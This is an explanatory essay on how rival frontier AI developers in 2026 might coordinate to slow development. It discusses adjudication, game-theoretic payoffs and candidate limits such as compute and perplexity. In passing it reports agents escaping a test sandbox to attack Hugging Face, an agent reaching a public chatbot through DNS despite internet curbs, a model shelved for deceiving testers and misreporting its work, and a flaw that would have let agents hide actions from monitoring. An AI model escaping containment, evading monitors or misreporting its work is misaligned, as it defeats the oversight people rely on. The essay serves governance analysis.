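# Who Could Restrain the Race to Build Frontier AI and Settle Disputes over Which Technologies Are Held Back

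## What would the body have to decide, and why is the question being asked now?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In 2026 the frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI; and Meta. They train a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and practice tasks through a program that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

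AI firms are racing to train, test and release each model before their competitors do, and then to start on the next one. A better model attracts customers, investors and researchers, who help make the next one possible. Governments also treat the race as a contest between countries, mainly the United States and China. Recently, developers have begun using their models to do the research that produces better models, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this loop.

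Some people who call for restraint in this race want a halt, in which developers stop building more capable models for a fixed time or until someone lifts the ban. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Others want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have.

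Restraint can also be conditional, so that a developer may take the next step once it meets some requirement and has to stop if it fails. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, ties the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike the calls for a moratorium at that time. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A condition can slow development, or halt it if nobody meets the requirement, so these forms of restraint overlap in practice. But they need different rules, because enforcing a speed limit requires someone to measure speed, while enforcing a condition requires a test and someone to judge the results.

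Restraints already exist on individual firms, but none covers all the competitors at once. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI also voluntarily paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks.

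### Four jobs

A shared restraint creates four jobs. Somebody has to choose the target, meaning the technology, capability or activity to be restrained. Somebody has to establish what each developer is doing. An adjudicator has to settle disputes between developers over whether a rule covers a given system or whether one of them has broken it. And somebody has to impose consequences on a developer that loses a dispute.

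Two invented firms, Larkfield and Brennock, have agreed to a rule that any training run above 10²⁷ operations needs a clean report from outside testers before it starts. Larkfield trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations, stops for three weeks, then trains the same model with another 6 × 10²⁶. It never asks for a report. Brennock, which has just delayed its own large run for two months while waiting for the testers, complains that Larkfield did a single run of 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations with a pause in the middle. Larkfield replies that it did two runs, both under the limit.

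Whoever wrote the rule chose training compute as the target, and set the number, before this dispute began. If they had chosen hacking skill instead, the two firms would be arguing about test scores.

Next, a third party has to find out how many operations there were and whether the second stage started from the first stage's parameters, because Brennock cannot see into Larkfield's data centre and Larkfield has an incentive to describe its own logs favourably. Even if an inspector confirms all of this and the firms agree on every number, they will still disagree about what "a training run" is. Further inspection cannot settle that question, so it needs a ruling.

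If the ruling goes against Larkfield, the body might fine it, expel it from the scheme, or order it to keep the model off the market until testers have examined it. If Larkfield releases the model anyway and nothing happens, Brennock will have given up two months of sales to follow a rule that other firms can ignore, and it will probably not wait next time.

This work may be split among several bodies. A legislature could choose the target, independent evaluators could gather the facts, a court or an expert panel could rule, and a ministry could collect the fines. An organisation that does one of these jobs well may be useless at another. Under Amodei's plan, much of the fact-finding would go to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

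### July to September 2026

In 2023, an open letter whose signatories included Musk proposed a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught developers little about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind after a summer in which one of the risks materialized, and now believes that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

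Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the agents had escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so the tests would show the models' true capabilities, and that the attack was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

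Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Avcioglu adds that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and that, by OpenAI's account, no OpenAI customer data was affected. METR's outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), followed on 26 August. The damage was small, but the order of events is a problem for anyone designing a system of restraint, because Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong in its own tests.

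On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that could be used to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, rightly stresses that the signatories asked for preparations to make coordination possible and did not call for a slower pace now. The statement also does not specify who would operate the tools.

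The statement carried weight because of who signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at the launch in its title, and Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than the text and wrote that the laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Two days after the launch, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

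Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for slowing down. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worries, though this is only one executive's guess, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second includes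 forms of coordination that are "legally challenging" and need government support, by which he mainly means relief from competition law.

His rivals answered the same day. Musk, whom The Indian Express describes as a former vocal critic of Anthropic, posted "Dario is right" an hour later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed working through. Berkowitz writes that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but wonders whether they agree on what "slow" means.

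The doubt is fair. Of the three replies, only Altman's contained a specific commitment, and agreeing to be monitored falls short of agreeing to slow down. Altman did say in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and postponing a share offering costs a company more than posting on social media. The next day he disagreed with Amodei on one point, writing that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

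Hassabis had made his own proposal in July, calling for a US-backed standards body. It would be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. By 15 September OpenAI had said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a similar body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional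 name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join calls for a coordinated approach. In a post on 15 September, he wrote that it is up to each laboratory to find a pace at which it can train safely, and that each has good reason to do so. He also said that companies already face significant liability for harm, and that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes his argument that customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. It also cites Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks a company should pause when it finds that a product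 is unsafe, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

The argument from customers has some force for products on sale, but much less for the Hugging Face attack, where an internal research model that OpenAI had not released was responsible for much of the activity. Liability might apply in such a case, but only after the harm. People at Meta also disagree, as the chief scientist of its AI division, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement.

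Others were hostile too. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by the firms to steer the rules that are supposed to bind them. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had already conceded that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead.

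### The answers on offer

The proposals for who should do the four jobs fall into four groups. The industry could do them itself, through a body such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A national or European regulator could do them under a statute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include testing, auditing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An international authority could hold developers in rival countries, above all the United States and China, to the same limits. The fourth option, which Zuckerberg and Huang prefer, is to have no such body and let each developer set its own pace under pressure from its customers and the courts.

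## Why would rival developers need an adjudicator instead of slowing down alone?

Letting each developer set its own pace, as Zuckerberg and Huang prefer, would require no new institution or change in the law. Whether this could work depends on what a developer loses by slowing down while its rivals carry on. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

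Larkfield and Brennock, the two invented firms, can each pace or race. The illustrative scores below show how good each outcome is for a firm, counting profit, market position and safety.

| | Brennock paces | Brennock races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield paces | 3 each | Larkfield 1, Brennock 4 |
| Larkfield races | Larkfield 4, Brennock 1 | 2 each |

If Larkfield expects Brennock to pace, it gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, because customers and investors go to the better model. If it expects Brennock to race, it gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Either way, racing is worth 1 more. Brennock reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or misinformed. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

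Now suppose an adjudicator can impose a penalty that costs a firm F, in the same units. Let p be the probability that it rules against a firm that really did race, and q the probability that it wrongly rules against a firm that paced. If Brennock paces, Larkfield can expect 3 − qF from pacing and 4 − pF from racing. Pacing is at least as good when

3 − qF ≥ 4 − pF, or (p − q)F ≥ 1.

If Brennock races, the comparison is between 1 − qF and 2 − pF, which gives the same condition.

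If p is 0.5, half of all racers get away with it. If the adjudicator wrongly condemns 5% of the firms that comply, F must be at least 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If it wrongly condemns 30%, F must be at least 1/0.2, or 5. The adjudicator catches the same share of racers in both cases, but the penalty has to more than double because a firm that is often punished for breaches it never committed has less reason to comply. If p and q are equal, no penalty is large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

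Heavier penalties also can't fully make up for bad rulings. With q at 0.3 and F at 5, a firm that always follows the rule expects to lose 1.5 to wrongful penalties. It ends up with 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get from an unrestrained race, so neither firm should sign up. With q at 0.05 it keeps almost 2.9. Using the smallest penalty that works, the scheme beats an open race only if q is less than half of p. (This assumes the fine leaves the industry. If it went to the rival, wrongful fines would tend to even out, but the firms would have a reason to accuse each other.)

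### Which assumptions matter

The gain from racing in this example is 1 whatever the rival does. If the gain is some larger amount g, the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ g, so deterring a firm that expects to gain tens of billions of dollars from racing would take a penalty at least that large. The calculation also assumes that somebody can collect the penalty and that the firms know roughly what p and q are.

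Another assumption is that the firms play only once. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other without an adjudicator. If Larkfield races, Brennock can race in every later round, so Larkfield gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round after that. Racing therefore leaves Larkfield no better off as long as it values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, lists the standard requirements for sustained cooperation between rivals. The players must be patient, the game must continue indefinitely, and everyone must see perfectly what the others do. Dasdan argues that AI development doesn't meet these requirements. Perfect visibility does look out of reach for now, since OpenAI took nearly a week to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, and a competitor would have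 seen even less. Recursive self-improvement could also end the game, because a developer that gains a permanent lead will not face another round in which its rivals can punish it.

The scores could also be wrong. Suppose both firms fear the race so much that racing against a pacing rival is worth 2.5 to them instead of 4. Larkfield then prefers to pace if Brennock paces (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if Brennock races (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual pacing is stable once the firms reach it, but mistrust stands in the way. With these numbers, Larkfield should pace if it thinks there is at least a two in three chance that Brennock will pace.

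An assurance game needs someone both firms trust to tell them whether the other is slowing down, even if it doesn't strictly need a penalty. A false finding that Brennock has raced could be enough to start the race.

It's hard to tell which of these games firms are in from what their executives say, and what the firms have given up is better evidence. In July Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which fits an assurance game, but a firm that planned to cheat would say the same thing.

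### The case for slowing down alone

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall (2026) quotes at length and agrees with, he writes that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, whether measured by market share, revenue growth or capability, and that by their own account their lead is widening. He thinks an antitrust exemption would let them form a cartel, and a regulatory approval process would displace product liability. He also objects to sending METR's evaluators to police competitors who are behind the frontier, because he considers METR too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

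Sacks doesn't think slowing down would be much of a sacrifice. Both firms face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack, and unpredictable models already do worse in the market. He argues that after the Hugging Face attack, trading some raw power for reliability is good business. Slowing down would also earn the firms goodwill and leave time for a more sensible debate about regulation, whereas making restraint conditional on their preferred rules would look like blackmail. He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, which, if true, is a reason not to wait for one before slowing down.

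Zuckerberg extends the argument to every laboratory. He expects trust and alignment (getting a system to behave as its users intend) to become the capabilities that distinguish models, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports his warning that laboratories neglecting alignment could fall behind their competitors.

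He also proposes a restraint that a firm can adopt alone, which is to spend most of its computing power on serving users instead of recursive self-improvement. He says Meta has committed to this. He supports outside evaluation as well, and wants more evaluators from more varied backgrounds. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, writes in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* that alignment could be "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta nears the frontier.

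Sacks and Zuckerberg are disputing the game's payoff of 4. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce a careless racer's payoff by more than 1 on average, pacing is the better choice even without a new body. This is probably right for faults that customers can see. But liability is also a penalty, with a court as the adjudicator, and it has its own p, which depends on a victim suffering harm, tracing it to the developer and persuading the court. A firm that races and gets lucky pays no damages. Much of what worries Amodei also happens in internal research, before there is a product or a customer.

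The duopoly helps Sacks's argument less than it seems to, because two firms are enough for a prisoner's dilemma. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic gains, even if everyone else is far behind. Sacks may see this, because he suggests that the two firms could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But that would be an agreement between competitors rather than unilateral restraint, and competition law may or may not allow it.

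Later events have also weakened the premise. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026), published on 13 October, a month after the post, reported Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had reached the frontier with two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. The benchmark results that put Muse models ahead of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in coding and memory come from Meta itself, but the independent testing company Vals ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, where OpenAI's models had caused so much trouble. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had itself warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities.

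Forlini calls Meta a weakest link, meaning that a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing participant. This is a slight overstatement, because the frontier would probably advance more slowly with one firm pushing it than with five. But every firm that slowed down would lose ground to Meta and would have to decide how long it could accept that.

### What the developers did on their own

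If the simple game were the whole truth, no developer would ever slow down alone. OpenAI did so twice in under three months.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post was published. OpenAI attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security standards and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity being monitored. A company has an incentive to present its restraint as expensive,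 but stopping this much work must have had some cost.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that should have had no live internet access found that it could get answers from a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, by OpenAI's count.

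On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. This is the best evidence for Sacks and Zuckerberg's view, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and customers wouldn't want an assistant that lies about its work. But a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it in research.

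Anthropic has held back work too. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (Beijing Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its models reached real outside systems during misconfigured tests. The newspaper gets the date of OpenAI's August post wrong, so its figure of 150 may be unreliable.

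So developers do sometimes slow down alone, and the simple game's payoffs are too pessimistic for these cases. But each company was reacting to a problem in its own models or test environments, and the training pauses lasted weeks at most. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. A developer can lose 11 days without falling behind its rivals, so these pauses are little evidence of whether it would give up a year.

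The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier case in which the company cut off internal access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

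That judgement can be wrong. The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI had announced tighter controls. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) takes this as a sign that those controls were insufficient. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that disclosure, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known for three weeks that OpenAI was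 training again.

Anthropic had already dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much the same reasoning as in the payoff table, since a developer can slow down without losing its lead only if its rivals are far behind.

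The change was at least candid, since a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much. It also answers Sacks fairly, because a developer with a large lead can't use this excuse. But under a company's own policy, the company decides what counts as a significant lead.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out how developers might pause together. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* has five steps:

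1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
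4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | What a firm risks by carrying on |
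|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by all of them | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Fines |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were close to the voluntary version, except that no other developer had to follow. Alaga and Schuett like that version least. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible, and that the law should eventually require pausing. Under a pausing agreement, an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, would settle conflicts. But Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and a firm that did could pay the penalty and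 carry on. In the payoff model, firms do this when the penalty is too small. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits of their scheme, only plausible reasons to expect them.

Every version depends on judgements that the paper leaves open. Somebody has to decide how dangerous a result must be before a model fails, and when the safeguards are good enough to resume. If the danger threshold is too low, developers will keep pausing unnecessarily, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will get through. Alaga and Schuett think the decision to resume will take discretion and a look at each case as a whole.

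Someone also has to judge whether developers cheated on the tests. A developer could train its model to pass them, or release a version that differs from the one the auditors saw. The leading firm might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, while a firm that has fallen behind might want one so it can catch up.

The hardest judgement may be which models count as "similar". In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. If the scheme had been in force and an auditor had failed Astra, the adjudicator would have had to decide whether Meta must also stop work on Muse Wonder, which Vals later ranked first on cybersecurity tasks. The two models look similar in capability. Meta could reply that Muse differs in architecture, size or training data, which Alaga and Schuett list as possible criteria,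 and that Astra's failed test proves nothing about Muse. An adjudicator that reads "similar" broadly will stop more firms whose models are harmless, which raises q, while one that reads it narrowly will let more dangerous models through, which lowers p.

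## Which technologies could a rule single out, and where would firms dispute it?

Meta and OpenAI could argue for months about whether Muse and Astra are "similar". A rule-maker could avoid some of this by choosing a target that is easier to count, but the things easiest to count are often poor guides to danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this trade-off for the conditions under which countries might relax a limit. An accurate condition tracks the real level of risk, and a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether anyone has met it, but more accurate conditions are usually less verifiable. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards satisfying the condition, whatever its purpose. The same problems arise in choosing a target.

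### What Amodei would limit

The law firm Holland & Knight finds three possible limits in the second step of Amodei's September plan. Developers could agree to restrict training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. They could also agree on capability checkpoints, where a model that reaches a given capability must meet certain conditions before its developer takes it further. In the law firm's example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities without human help at a certain success rate would first need certifications of its alignment.

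Amodei's proposed restrictions widened between June and November. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* used training compute only to decide which models need testing. Outside testers would check models above a threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous model's deployment. By November he wanted powers over training too, including "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

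Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He and Amodei therefore agree on pacing but not on what to pace. A rule that limited only public release would not have covered the unreleased model behind much of the Hugging Face attack.

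Firms could also dispute which companies a rule covers. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and even SAFA's planners have not settled what a frontier model is.

The table covers the four targets from Amodei's September plan, as well as pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November, and the release of open weights.

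| Target | How to measure it | Who loses most | What that firm would argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count operations, from chip records or from the size of the model and its data | Firms that rely on very large runs | More efficient rivals can build the same model under the limit |
| Structure of training runs | Check which stages, data and practice tasks a run includes | Firms that gain most from the restricted stage | Rivals get the same gains from another stage |
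| Pretraining loss | Test how well the model predicts text it has not seen | Firms with the best base models | The score depends on the test text and leaves out later training |
| Measured capabilities | Test hacking, biology and long tasks done alone | Firms that lead in the tested skill | The test was set up unfairly, and defenders need the skill |
| AI used to improve AI | Time the gap before a new model joins research, or estimate how much it speeds research up | Firms that have automated the most research | The work was for safety, or the model was an ordinary coding tool |
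| Release of open weights | Check whether the parameters are public, and test the model without safeguards | Firms that publish their models, and businesses that build on them | Closed models have caused serious incidents too |

### Compute and the training run

For a standard language model, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about

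6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just inside a limit of 10²⁶. But an inspector might work from the chips instead. If 40,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer is over.

Both sums can be right, because the chips may also have been used for failed runs, small experiments, and running an older model to generate training data for the new one. The developer will say none of this was training, while its rival will point out that the new model would be worse without it.

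A compute limit most hurts firms whose less efficient algorithms make them depend on scale. These firms have a reasonable complaint, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Finke accepts for this reason that a cap on compute would not stop progress.

Compute remains an attractive target for a rule because it is hard to hide. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs, but that a few can run it afterwards. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, which *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* describes as a significant source of leverage.

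A limit on the structure of training would apply to one stage instead of training as a whole. Frontier models first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training follows, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August. Developers can stop one stage and continue others. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January but continued small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

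How much such a rule would hold a firm back depends on where the firm's progress is coming from, which changes over time. By OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step. A freeze on pretraining would not have restricted that work. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the same freeze would now hold OpenAI back a lot.

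AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a blunter rule for a temporary pause, under which companies might have to use all of their compute for inference, which means running finished models. Meta, with its enormous number of users, would find this much easier than a small laboratory with few customers, and the laboratory would complain that the rule rewards firms for their size. Firms would also dispute whether the rule allows them to use a model to write training data for its successor, since this is inference too. That is presumably why the proposal mentions a minimum amount of external inference.

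### OpenAI's alternative

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. OpenAI saw major advances in hacking and mathematics below 0.8, and groundbreaking mathematical results began at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token is 37% at a score of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

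Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

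A limit on log-perplexity has one big advantage over a compute limit, because a firm can't get round it by pretraining more efficiently. But two firms' scores are hard to compare. Suppose Larkfield's and Brennock's models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. Larkfield's software cuts the passage into 250 tokens and Brennock's cuts it into 200. Larkfield's log-perplexity, which is the loss per token, is 200/250 = 0.8, and Brennock's is 200/200 = 1.0. If the rule forbids scores below 0.9, Larkfield is in breach and Brennock isn't, though neither model is better at predicting the passage.

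Microsoft has suggested dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which would fix this. It has also reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could compare that score directly with OpenAI's because MAI-2 Base splits text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test text. The test text is OpenAI's internal code, so a rival might reasonably object to a limit based on how well its own model predicts that code.

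The more serious problem, which GPT-5.2 illustrates, is that a model can become much more capable without its perplexity improving. Pachocki concedes that teaching a model to reason step by step has this effect. He also admits that perplexity measures no task anyone cares about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the lowest possible perplexity, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could be badly wrong.

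According to thezvi, Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but he complains that the company has not named a concrete alternative. He adds that securities law may restrict what it can publish so soon after its share offering. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* expresses doubt that rivals and open-weight developers will accept a shared cap. Perplexity seems more useful for tracking one developer's progress from model to model than for deciding which of two developers has exceeded a cap.

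### AI that improves AI

To slow recursive self-improvement, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to improve the next one. The responsible authority could extend the wait, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for its own models that advance the frontier, though safety and security work can use a new model immediately.

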